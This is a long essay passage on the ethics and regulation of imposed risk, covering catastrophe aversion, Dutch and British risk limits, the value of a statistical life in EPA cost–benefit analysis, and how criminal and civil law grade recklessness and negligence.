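Ann and Bob face a shared shock if they travel in the same boat, which has a 0.1 chance of sinking and drowning them both. A double death is then ten times as likely as with independent risks, although neither person is in more danger. In the last row, a coin toss decides which of them takes the whole 0.2 risk. Before the toss, their risks are equal, and the chance of each death toll is the same as if Ann had to take the whole risk. A fair lottery can therefore give people equal risks without making a disaster more likely.

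Equalising risks can even make a disaster less likely. Suppose two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A policy then gives each a risk of 3/8. The chance that both die rises to 9/64 if the risks stay independent, and to 3/8 if one event would kill both, but it falls to 0 if at most one of them can die. Bernard and colleagues prove that, for two people, equalising risks increases the chance of a double death unless the correlation falls far enough. A better car navigation system, for example, might equalise the risks of good and bad drivers while exposing all of them to the same software fault.

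With three people, it can be unclear which option is more catastrophic. In another of their examples, the individual risks of death change from 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to 1/2 each, and every pair of risks is uncorrelated before and after the change. The chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to 0, but the chance that at least two die rises from 7/16 to 3/4. A planner who wants only to avoid three deaths would accept the change, while one who wants to avoid two or more would reject it.

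### Whether dying together is worse

People don't always want to avoid simultaneous deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying whether they fly together or on separate aircraft. If they fly separately, one will certainly die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that all survive and a 1 in 4 chance that all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together.

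The President and Vice President of the United States, by contrast, travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. Losing both at once would do more damage than losing them at different times, because each can replace the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number is 200 in both cases, but he gave priority to preventing the first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad as 200 deaths. These cases support judging large accidents by the further losses they cause, which a fixed penalty for each additional death captures badly.

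### What surveys and experiments find

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents worse. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, more than 70 percent of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10 percent.

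An early test of Keeney's ideas gave the opposite result. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for everyone. Of the 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain loss when the group had 100 people. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. If a lottery chooses the victim, everyone has a 1 in 100 risk under both options, so the test measures attitudes to death tolls more than attitudes to unequal risks.

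Keller and Sarin also asked participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Giving everyone a low dose would leave each with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would reduce their risk to 5 percent but leave the 50 southerners at 15 percent. Both options have an expected ten deaths. Of the 53 participants, 52 chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal risks produce a wider spread of death tolls. But the spread is only slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. Participants' choices almost perfectly matched their answers about which option was fairer, so they were probably motivated by concern for the southerners rather than by the spread.

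Wording can also reverse people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people without treatment. One programme would certainly leave 400 dead, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78 percent chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain result. Druckman later gave people both descriptions together, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

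The type of hazard and the person choosing may matter too. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, and Hubert and colleagues found it among 22 senior French officials. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. His estimates imply that people judge an accident's badness in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so one accident with ten deaths is about as bad as seven accidents with one death each. Some participants explained that the authorities were responsible for frequent small accidents, while rare large ones were a matter of chance.

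All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to disasters on the scale Sunstein had in mind. Experiments with real money can test whether people like to share a fate. In one, participants would pay more to insure against independent losses than against losses that everyone would suffer together, but other experiments gave mixed results. People may also accept large accidents because they cannot grasp large numbers, so each additional death moves them less. Their answers would then be poor evidence that additional deaths matter less.

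### Limits on individual risks and on disasters

Regulators often set one limit on the risk to any individual and apply a separate test to accidents that could kill many people. In the Netherlands, the individual limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. According to NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, the calculation assumes that a person stands outdoors and unprotected in one place all year. Where the risk exceeds the limit, the law allows no homes or large offices and strictly restricts less vulnerable buildings such as sports halls. The limit doesn't protect people at the business that creates the risk.

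The limit also does not depend on how many people live in a place. Suppose a chemical plant near a village would expose ten residents to a yearly risk of two in a million, while the same plant near a town would expose 10,000 people to a risk of 0.5 in a million. The limit rules out the village site and allows the town site, although the expected number of deaths is 250 times as high in the town. If one explosion could kill everyone nearby, the town would also face a far larger disaster.

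Dutch planners used to calculate a separate "group risk" for such accidents. The Environment and Planning Act keeps the individual limit but, according to NIPV, replaces the group risk with "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds. Municipalities must consider these dangers in their plans, and anyone who builds in a fire area needs protective measures. Officials still have to weigh and justify the risk to groups, though in a less technical way, according to Omgevingsweb's *Inhoudelijke veranderingen externe veiligheid* (2020).

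Some parties wanted to confine these areas to places with a yearly risk above one in 100 million. The government refused in a letter published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official record. At about a third of companies, that boundary lay inside the site or only just beyond it, so municipalities would not have had to consider accidents with effects further away. The Dutch approach therefore makes planners consider improbable disasters, but it gives up a fixed limit on the probability of a given death toll, and two municipalities can weigh the same danger differently.

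British regulators leave more room for judgment about individual risks. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public. It regards risks below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The public limit is 100 times the Dutch one, though the two bodies calculate the risk differently. HSE also sets a limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

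Regulators can extend this limit to other death tolls by drawing a line on a graph of the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, uses a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales for chemical sites. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must then be ten times as rare, so the limit for 500 deaths is once in 50,000 years. A catastrophe-averse regulator would use a steeper line. With a slope of −2, the limit for 500 deaths would be once in 500,000 years. HSE noted that research had questioned giving large accidents this extra weight, and told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

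Even without a steeper slope, enforcing a line at every point can favour the more dangerous plant. Suppose one plant's only possible accident would kill 50 people and happen once in 4,000 years on average. The plant breaks the British limit, although it has only 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second plant has many possible accidents, killing from one to 50 people, and stays just below the line for every death toll. It passes with about 0.045 expected deaths a year, more than three times as many. Rheinberger and Treich report that Evans and Verlander showed that whether a plant passes such a test depends only on its worst point. A regulator who uses the line accepts more deaths on average to keep particular kinds of accident rare.

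HSE has been reluctant to take enforcement action based on the disaster limit alone. By 2009 it estimated that about 50 of roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE said it would not compel a company to reduce a risk solely because of its possible death toll, and asked companies to take affordable measures voluntarily.

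The possibility of a large accident can still affect what British law requires. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* says that the operator of a nuclear site must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgment should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". This lets regulators demand more spending to prevent disasters without specifying how much worse a large accident is, but makes it harder for companies to predict what they must do. In March 2026 the government announced that an independent panel would review how regulators and the nuclear industry interpret the framework for tolerable risks (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

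## The value of a statistical life and cost–benefit analysis

A regulator has to compare money with a reduction in risk to judge whether a safety measure costs grossly more than it achieves. Government agencies in many countries do this by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Officials can then multiply the number of deaths a policy is expected to prevent by this price, subtract the policy's costs and rank policies by the result, which makes calculating expected value a routine administrative procedure.

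### A price for small risks

Suppose a contaminant in the water gives each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, so the expected number of deaths is one. If each person would pay $100 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. Dividing one person's $100 payment by the 0.00001 risk it removes gives the same figure.

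The value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that it is not the value of a human life. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk probably doesn't have $5 million to remove a 1 in 2 risk, so the rate can't simply be scaled up to large risks, including a large risk of catastrophe from AI.

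A simple model shows what the rate depends on. Let w be a person's lifetime wealth, including future earnings, and p her risk of death. Suppose money is worth nothing to her if she dies, and gives her a utility of u(w) if she lives. Her expected utility is (1 − p) × u(w), and the amount she would pay per unit of risk is:

VSL = u(w) / ((1 − p) × u′(w))

Here u′(w) is the utility of an extra dollar. The numerator is the utility she loses by dying, and the denominator is the expected utility she gives up with each dollar. If u(w) is the square root of w and her risk is small, the value of a statistical life is about twice her wealth, or $10 million for someone with $5 million.

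### Wages and questionnaires

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages. If a roofing job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job on the ground, and adds 1 in 10,000 to the worker's yearly risk of death, the roofer is accepting $1,000 for that added risk, which implies a value of $10 million. In practice, economists compare thousands of workers and try to allow for differences in education, industry and working conditions.

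Estimates of the value of a statistical life based on wages can be too high or too low. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are. Part of the extra pay may be for dirt or night shifts, which would make the estimate too high. People who don't much mind danger are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate the extra pay other people would want for the same risk. A worker with no other offer may get no extra pay.

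Surveys can cover other people and other risks, but respondents spend no real money and often have trouble with small probabilities. Suppose they would pay $50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, but only $60 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a value of $5 million per statistical life and the second $3 million, so the estimate depends on the size of the risk the researcher asks about.

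The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still bases its estimate on old studies of both kinds. *Revisiting EPA's VSL* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2023) counts 17 wage studies and five surveys, all from 1974 to 1991, and concludes that there is enough newer research to revise the estimate. According to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, EPA's figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which the agency adjusts for inflation and income growth. Adjusting for inflation alone gives nearly $12 million in 2025 dollars.

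The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The whole increase comes from rising prices and real incomes. Britain's Department for Transport has in recent years valued preventing a road death at a little over £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Much of the gap must come from methods, since Americans are not five times as rich as Britons. The British figure is based on surveys, while the American department relies on wages.

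According to EPA (2024) guidelines, the ideal value of a statistical life would be based on the preferences of the people a policy affects and reflect the type of risk. For a site contaminated with carcinogens, it would measure what nearby residents would pay to reduce their own cancer risk. EPA lacks the time and money to measure this for every policy, so its analysts use existing estimates.

### From soot to net benefit

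In 2024, the EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson explains how the agency analyses a rule like this. Analysts estimate what controls companies would install, what these would cost and how much they would cut emissions. They then work out how much less pollution people would breathe and how much this would lower their risks of death and illness. Finally, they put a money value on the benefits and compare it with the costs.

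Suppose a city has a million adults, 10,000 of whom die each year. Controls costing $100 million a year would lower its soot level from 10 to 9 micrograms, and studies suggest that each one-microgram drop reduces the death rate by 0.7 percent. The controls would then prevent 70 deaths a year. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the annual benefit is $700 million, or $600 million after subtracting the cost of the controls.

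For the real rule, EPA's central estimate of the cost in 2032 was about $590 million. Robinson reports benefits of more than $22 billion in that year, with 2,000 or more deaths averted. The upper figures in EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) are 4,500 premature deaths avoided and net benefits of $46 billion. If we count only 2,000 averted deaths and no other benefit, the rule would break even with a value of a statistical life of $295,000. Almost any estimate from wages or surveys would therefore support the rule, and the result depends much more on whether analysts count the deaths at all than on which estimate they use.

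Economists usually justify relying on such totals with a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they never pay. Suppose a looser limit would save a plant's owners $3 million a year and give each of 10,000 neighbours an extra 1 in 50,000 risk of death. That is 0.2 expected deaths, or a loss of $2 million. The owners could give each neighbour $200 and keep $1 million, so the looser limit passes.

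If the owners actually paid each neighbour $200, and that was enough, everyone would have a better prospect and ex ante Pareto would favour the change. If they paid nothing, the neighbours would be worse off, as in Hansson's factory case. Defenders of the test reply that most people gain from some policies and lose from others, and that taxes can help the losers more cheaply than safety rules can. This repeats the long-run argument for expected value. It offers nothing to the neighbour who dies, and it works badly for people who live beside one polluting plant after another.

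### What American agencies stopped counting

In 1981, Ronald Reagan required American agencies to show that the benefits of major rules would outweigh their costs. Bill Clinton's 1993 order required only that benefits "justify" costs, as The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) recounts. The first Trump administration gave agencies a budget for the costs their rules imposed and told them to eliminate two rules for each new one. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) notes that neither requirement considered benefits. Joe Biden repealed Trump's order in 2021.

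The White House Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to do these analyses in Circular A-4. The 2023 revision set a default discount rate of 2 percent a year and recommended ways to give more weight to effects on poorer people. In January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14192 required agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one and directed the budget office to bring back the 2003 version of the circular, which uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. Preventing a death 20 years from now, valued at $10 million, is worth about $6.7 million today at 2 percent but only $2.6 million at 7 percent.

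The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) still requires agencies to assess both the costs and the benefits of a planned rule, and Robinson notes that Trump extended this requirement to more agencies.

In January 2026, however, EPA (2026) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change came in its analysis of pollution limits for new gas turbines. EPA estimated that the rule would save companies $34 million to $87 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3 percent discount rate, and lower nitrogen oxide emissions in 2032 by 15 to 296 tons. It described the illnesses and deaths that this pollution can cause, but didn't estimate how many the rule would prevent or add.

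EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It especially criticized average benefits per ton, since the harm from a ton of pollution depends on the weather, the local chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. This criticism of the averages is fair, but uncertainty is a reason to report a wide range. Robinson warns that leaving the benefits out gives the false impression that they are zero. Hubbell and Krupnick add that EPA had reported ranges for decades. They also point out that EPA kept its dollar estimates of the costs, which are uncertain too, and discussed that uncertainty in only six lines.

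EPA also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets national standards. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that expert reviews have consistently found no level of fine particles below which the risk of death disappears, though the shape of the relationship is less certain below 8 micrograms. Hansson explains that even a large effect can be hard to find because, as a rough rule, epidemiologists can reliably detect a cause only if it raises the rate of a disease by about 10 percent. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a pollutant could kill one more in every hundred without showing up in their data. That risk is far above the limits usually proposed for acceptable risks, which are between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

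EPA used the new method again in October, when its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) examined looser requirements for some oil and gas wells. The summary gives the economic gain in dollars and the increase in emissions in a separate table. An official who compares only the dollar figures in effect values the harm from those emissions at zero. EPA says it will resume assigning dollar values to these effects once it is confident enough in the modelling, but that may take a long time. The Regulatory Review's *The Opposite of Smart Regulation* (2026) reports that the agency lost almost a quarter of its Ph.D. scientists in a year.

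The soot standard has survived so far. In *National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Particulate Matter* (2025), EPA announced that it would revisit the standard and estimated its cost at $7 billion over 20 years, less than a third of the benefit that EPA had earlier estimated for 2032 alone. EPA then asked a federal appeals court to strike the standard down, partly because the agency had not considered costs when setting it. The court unanimously refused in June 2026, as Daly reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). Under a 2001 Supreme Court decision, the Clean Air Act doesn't let EPA consider costs in setting this kind of standard, so the cost–benefit analysis could inform the public but not determine the limit.

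### Who would pay, and how much

Hansson rejects the idea that officials need a price at all. In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), he describes a "fallacy of pricing", the inference that because we must weigh a risk against benefits, we must also put a price on it. People weigh friendships against careers without pricing either. An economist can reply that decisions about safety imply a price anyway. If an agency spends $100 million to prevent two deaths when it could have prevented 20 for the same money, it lets 18 more people die than it had to. This is a good argument for comparing the cost per death prevented across policies, but it doesn't show that the right price is what people would pay.

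Willingness to pay rises with income. In the simple model above, the value of a statistical life is $18 million for someone with $9 million and $2 million for someone with $1 million. If agencies used these figures, a clean-up in a rich suburb would count nine times as much as one that saved the same number of lives in a poor town. Agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody.

Using a single figure for everyone can make poor people worse off when they pay for their own protection. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 a person and removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. At $10 million per life, the measure passes because the reduction is worth $100. But the person with $1 million values it at only $20 and might prefer to spend the $50 on food or heating. This objection doesn't apply if a company pays and cannot pass on the cost.

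The single figure also hides differences in age and type of risk. In 2002, officials in the Bush administration tried to value people over 70 at more than a third less than younger people, which caused a political controversy. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission valued children at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. It withdrew that policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A single figure gives the same value to a policy that adds 60 years to a child's life as to one that adds a few months to the life of someone already dying, though a defender can say that it treats everyone as equals.

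The total also does not show how the risk is spread. One expected death has the same price whether a thousand people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk or a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. The price is the same whether the deaths would come one by one or in a single disaster, although some regulators set separate limits for disasters. Analysts can add a table that shows who bears the risk, but the table does not change the net benefit.

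### Victims with names

Governments often spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent a death among people nobody can name. Hansson illustrates the difference with an example in which 1,000 people are exposed to each of two chemicals. The first gives five of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can tell who the victims are. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, but nobody can find out which five people it made ill. The suffering is the same, and Hansson finds it hard to justify treating the two groups differently.

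Ex ante views offer a partial defence. On these views, the miner's very high risk gives him a stronger claim than any of the thousands of people whose risk a new guard rail would slightly reduce. But this doesn't justify stricter rules for the first chemical, because each of the 1,000 people faces the same extra risk of 0.5 percent from either chemical before anyone falls ill, and the liver cancer patients can be identified only later.

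In 1978, John Broome argued against pricing lives by asking what would change if the victims were known in advance. Suppose a road will kill one of 100,000 people, and each would accept $100 for the risk. The builders could compensate everyone for $10 million. If they knew that the victim would be Ms. Smith, there might be no sum she would accept, and the road would then fail the compensation test. The road kills one person either way, so Broome doubted that not knowing her name could make the road acceptable. Economists answer that people do accept small risks for money and convenience, and that giving every future victim a veto would block nearly every road. This is again a dispute between ex ante and ex post views.

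### Paying to be safe and being paid for danger

Wage studies measure the extra pay people accept for risks they agree to take. The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns…* argues that the technical language around these studies hides moral decisions. A roofer can ask for more pay or look for other work, while a child who breathes soot can do neither. An economist can answer that a death is equally bad in both cases, and that spending more to prevent involuntary deaths leaves less to prevent others. An agency could use a higher value for risks that people particularly dread. British safety regulators, for example, have used double the usual value for cancer deaths.

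Imposed risks raise a deeper problem, because an analyst can ask either how much people would pay to avoid a risk or how much they would accept to bear it. The second question suits people who have a right to be safe, as Hansson thinks they do. For small risks, the simple model gives almost the same answer to both questions, although surveys often find a wide gap. For large risks, even the model gives very different answers. The table applies the model to Hansson's repairman and the people who would be at risk in his place, assuming each has a lifetime wealth of $5 million.

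| | Repairman, 0.9 risk | 100 people, 0.01 risk each | 10,000 people, 0.001 risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths × $10 million | $9 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Most they would pay to avoid the risk | $5 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Least they would accept to bear it | $495 million | $10 million | $100 million |

The repairman can't pay more than he owns, so the case for sparing him is weaker if we ask what he would pay than if we count expected deaths. If we ask what payment he would accept, he should be spared even in the gas leak. The amounts in the last row are proportional to the losses under the steep priority function that also implied he should be spared. They share its drawback, because no finite payment would make up for certain death, so one person facing it could block any project.

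### Weighting the dollars

A distributional weight makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. To calculate the weight, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 suggested dividing the person's income by the median income and raising the result to the power −1.4. A dollar then counts as about $2.60 for someone on half the median income and 38 cents for someone on twice the median. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the budget office kept its recommendations on weighting after public comment. They lapsed when the 2003 version returned. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use such weights to overcome a bias against people with low incomes.

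Weights correct for the fact that a dollar matters less to the rich, but they don't make everyone's safety count equally. In 2014, the economists James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich and the legal scholar Matthew Adler compared the value of a statistical life with social welfare functions, which rank policies by people's well-being instead of by money. These functions can be utilitarian or prioritarian. We can compare these methods for the person with $9 million and the person with $1 million, again using the square root of wealth to measure well-being.

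| Method | Value of the same small cut in risk for the richer person, relative to the poorer |
|---|---|
| What each would pay | 9 |
| One figure for everyone | 1 |
| What each would pay, weighted by the utility of a dollar | 3 |
| Utilitarian sum of well-being | 3 |
| Ex ante priority, square root | 1.7 |
| Ex ante priority, −1/x² | 0.11 |

Multiplying what someone would pay by the utility of a dollar to them gives the well-being at stake, so weighted payments agree with the utilitarian sum. Both favour the richer person, who would lose three times as much well-being by dying. An analyst who applied the same weights to the single $10 million figure would instead value the poorer person's safety three times as highly as the richer person's, though neither the single figure nor weighted payments favour the poorer person on their own. Agencies that combine the single figure with weights therefore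 need to say which inequality they are trying to correct.

The methods also respond differently to how much danger someone is already in. In the simple model, a person with a 0.9 risk of death would pay ten times as much for the same tiny reduction in risk as an equally rich person who is almost safe, because she will probably die and have no other use for the money. The utilitarian sum values the two reductions equally. An ex ante priority view can favour the person in greater danger because her prospects are worse, which is a better moral reason than her having little use for money.

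To use a social welfare function, an agency must compare different people's well-being and decide how much priority to give to people who are worse off. Cost–benefit analysts avoid these choices openly, but counting every dollar equally is also a choice about whose losses matter. Neither method accounts for whether people agreed to a risk, unless the analyst includes their refusal when valuing the outcomes.

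## Recklessness and negligence: how the law grades the imposing of risk

When criminal courts judge someone for exposing another person to a risk, they consider what the accused wanted, knew and had reason to do, which cost–benefit analysts leave out. If two people each expose a stranger to the same chance of death and both strangers die, one may be guilty of murder and the other of no crime. The courts' rules are therefore a good way to test Hansson's claim that probabilities and the values of outcomes don't determine how we should judge a risk.

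### Four grades of fault

The usual American scheme comes from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted in 1962 and later published with notes. By 1983, 34 states had enacted new criminal codes that the Code influenced to some extent. Antill (2022) describes the Code's four grades of fault as now dominant in American criminal law.

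Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person causes a death purposely if causing it is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She causes it recklessly if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.

The definition of recklessness has four requirements. The risk must be substantial, but the drafters gave no figure, so a jury has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is enough. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a surgeon who knows that one patient in five dies during an operation isn't reckless if all five would soon die without it. The person must be aware of the risk. And disregarding it must be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in her situation, which keeps small lapses out of the criminal courts. Criminal negligence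 requires the same kind of risk, but the gross deviation is the failure to notice it.

The Code's article on homicide, reprinted in Open Casebook, normally treats a purposeful or knowing killing as murder, a reckless killing as manslaughter, and a negligent killing as negligent homicide. A reckless killing can also be murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life.

Suppose a woman fires a rifle across a valley, and the shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a man walking on the far side. The table shows how the Code would treat her in five versions of the case.

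| What she has in mind | Grade | If he dies | If he is unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to kill him and tries a nearly hopeless shot | Purpose | Murder | Attempted murder |
| She is shooting at a target and wrongly thinks the bullet is practically certain to kill him | Knowledge, if a false belief counts | Murder | Attempted murder |
| She knows the risk and shoots for fun | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial | Manslaughter | Reckless endangerment |
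| She doesn't think about walkers, though a sign in front of her marks the path | Negligence | Negligent homicide | Usually no crime |
| She knows the risk and shoots a bear that is mauling her friend | None, because the risk is justified | No crime | No crime |

The walker's prospects are the same in every row. Only the last row clearly differs in expected value, because its prospect includes the friend's rescue.

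A shooter who judges the odds correctly can't be a knowing killer, since 1 in 1,000 is far from practical certainty. But imposing the same risk on enough people can count as knowing killing. In Hansson's gas leak example, if the neighbours' risks are independent, managers who release the gas can be practically certain that they will kill somebody. If they send in the repairman instead, they are aware of a 0.9 risk of death, which is high but short of practical certainty. Read literally, the definitions put releasing the gas in the higher grade.

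On the same reading, anyone who builds a tunnel so long that some worker will almost certainly die would be killing knowingly, but prosecutors don't treat tunnel builders as murderers. A lawyer can argue that the tunnel justifies the risk, or that a builder kills knowingly only if he knows which worker will die. The choice is again between counting deaths and looking at each person's risk.

### Two boys and a dustbin

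English judges used to count some people as reckless even though they had not noticed any risk, but changed the rule in 2003 in *R v G* (summarised in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and nearby buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised it might spread. But an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell*, required the jury to ask whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person, without allowing for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them.

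The House of Lords allowed their appeal. Lord Bingham thought that someone who doesn't perceive a risk may be guilty of "stupidity or lack of imagination", but that neither failing should lead to conviction for a serious crime. Under the new test, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. Unlike the American definition, this test doesn't require the risk to be substantial.

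Someone can be aware of a danger without actively thinking about it. In the High Court's *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006), a man who had been drinking and smoking cannabis ran across a street in Pembroke without looking and did £517 of damage to a car. His lawyer argued that anyone crossing a road thinks about his own safety, not about damaging cars. The court upheld his conviction because he knew he might collide with a car, a risk that includes damaging it, and had deliberately closed his mind to the danger. The boys did nearly two thousand times as much damage and were not reckless, so recklessness does not depend on how much harm someone does.

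### The barge and the formula

Civil courts decide who should pay for a loss, and they don't ask whether a careless person noticed the risk. The best-known statement of their test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a crowded pier in Manhattan after a tug's crew adjusted their moorings. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

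Judge Learned Hand, who later advised on the Model Penal Code, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if:

B < P × L

Hand gave no figures, but suppose that keeping an attendant aboard for the day costs $10 and prevents the barge from breaking loose and sinking, which would cause a loss of $50,000. On a busy winter day, when an unattended barge has a 1 in 500 chance of sinking this way, the expected loss is $100, so the owner should pay the attendant to stay. On a quiet summer day, when the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5, and the owner may let the attendant go ashore. Hand recognised that the danger varies with time and place, and remarked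 that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But this attendant had no excuse for being away during working hours on a busy day, so the court made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The formula is the expected value rule, applied to one precaution at a time. If we value a death at $10 million, the rifle shot has an expected cost of $10,000, and the shooter is negligent if she could have removed the risk for less. Walking a few metres to a safer spot would take almost no effort, so failing to do it is probably also a gross deviation. If the only precaution were a $9,000 barrier, omitting it would be negligent under the formula, but hardly gross enough for a criminal court. Hand's test would not require a $20,000 barrier, but British safety regulators still could, since they excuse a company only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

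### Risks against reasons

A similar calculation enters criminal law through the word "unjustifiable". In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan propose basing all of criminal law on it. They argue that there is only one rule, which is that people should act only when the interests they hope to advance, discounted by the chance of success, outweigh the risks they believe they are imposing on others. On this view, knowledge is the extreme case of believing that a risk is high, and purpose is usually the extreme case of having a bad reason.

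In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons reviews the book and asks whether its authors, who think punishment should reflect what people deserve, are "consequentialists in retributivist clothing". He agrees that courts must weigh risks against the reasons for imposing them, but denies that they must aim to maximize total welfare. He thinks they should also consider how a risk is distributed and concentrated.

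Simons also doubts that purpose and probability can be measured on a single scale. Kim and Larry both want to kill the same man. Larry fires at point-blank range, with a 99 percent chance of killing him, while Kim fires from across the room to make it more exciting, with a 30 percent chance. Kim's act has less than a third of the expected harm, but Simons doesn't think she is significantly less culpable. Alexander and Ferzan could answer that her reason is just as evil as Larry's and counts heavily against her. But that weight comes from what she wants, which an expected value calculation leaves out unless intention is counted as part of the outcomes.

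But an evil purpose doesn't always make imposing a risk wrong. Simons discusses a textbook case in which a man gives his hated aunt a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash, and it does. If he had no reason to think this flight was less safe than any other, the ticket improved her prospects, and she might have been glad to take it even knowing what he hoped for. Simons thinks the gift might well be justifiable. Intention therefore seems to matter less when the risk is ordinary and the person exposed to it would accept it.

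### Crimes in which nobody is hurt

If the walker survives the reckless shot, the shooter can still be guilty of an offence that the Model Penal Code pioneered. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a crime to recklessly do something that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove any harm, so the factory owner whose fumes never made her neighbour ill could have committed a crime, though the neighbour would normally have no civil claim for negligence without an injury.

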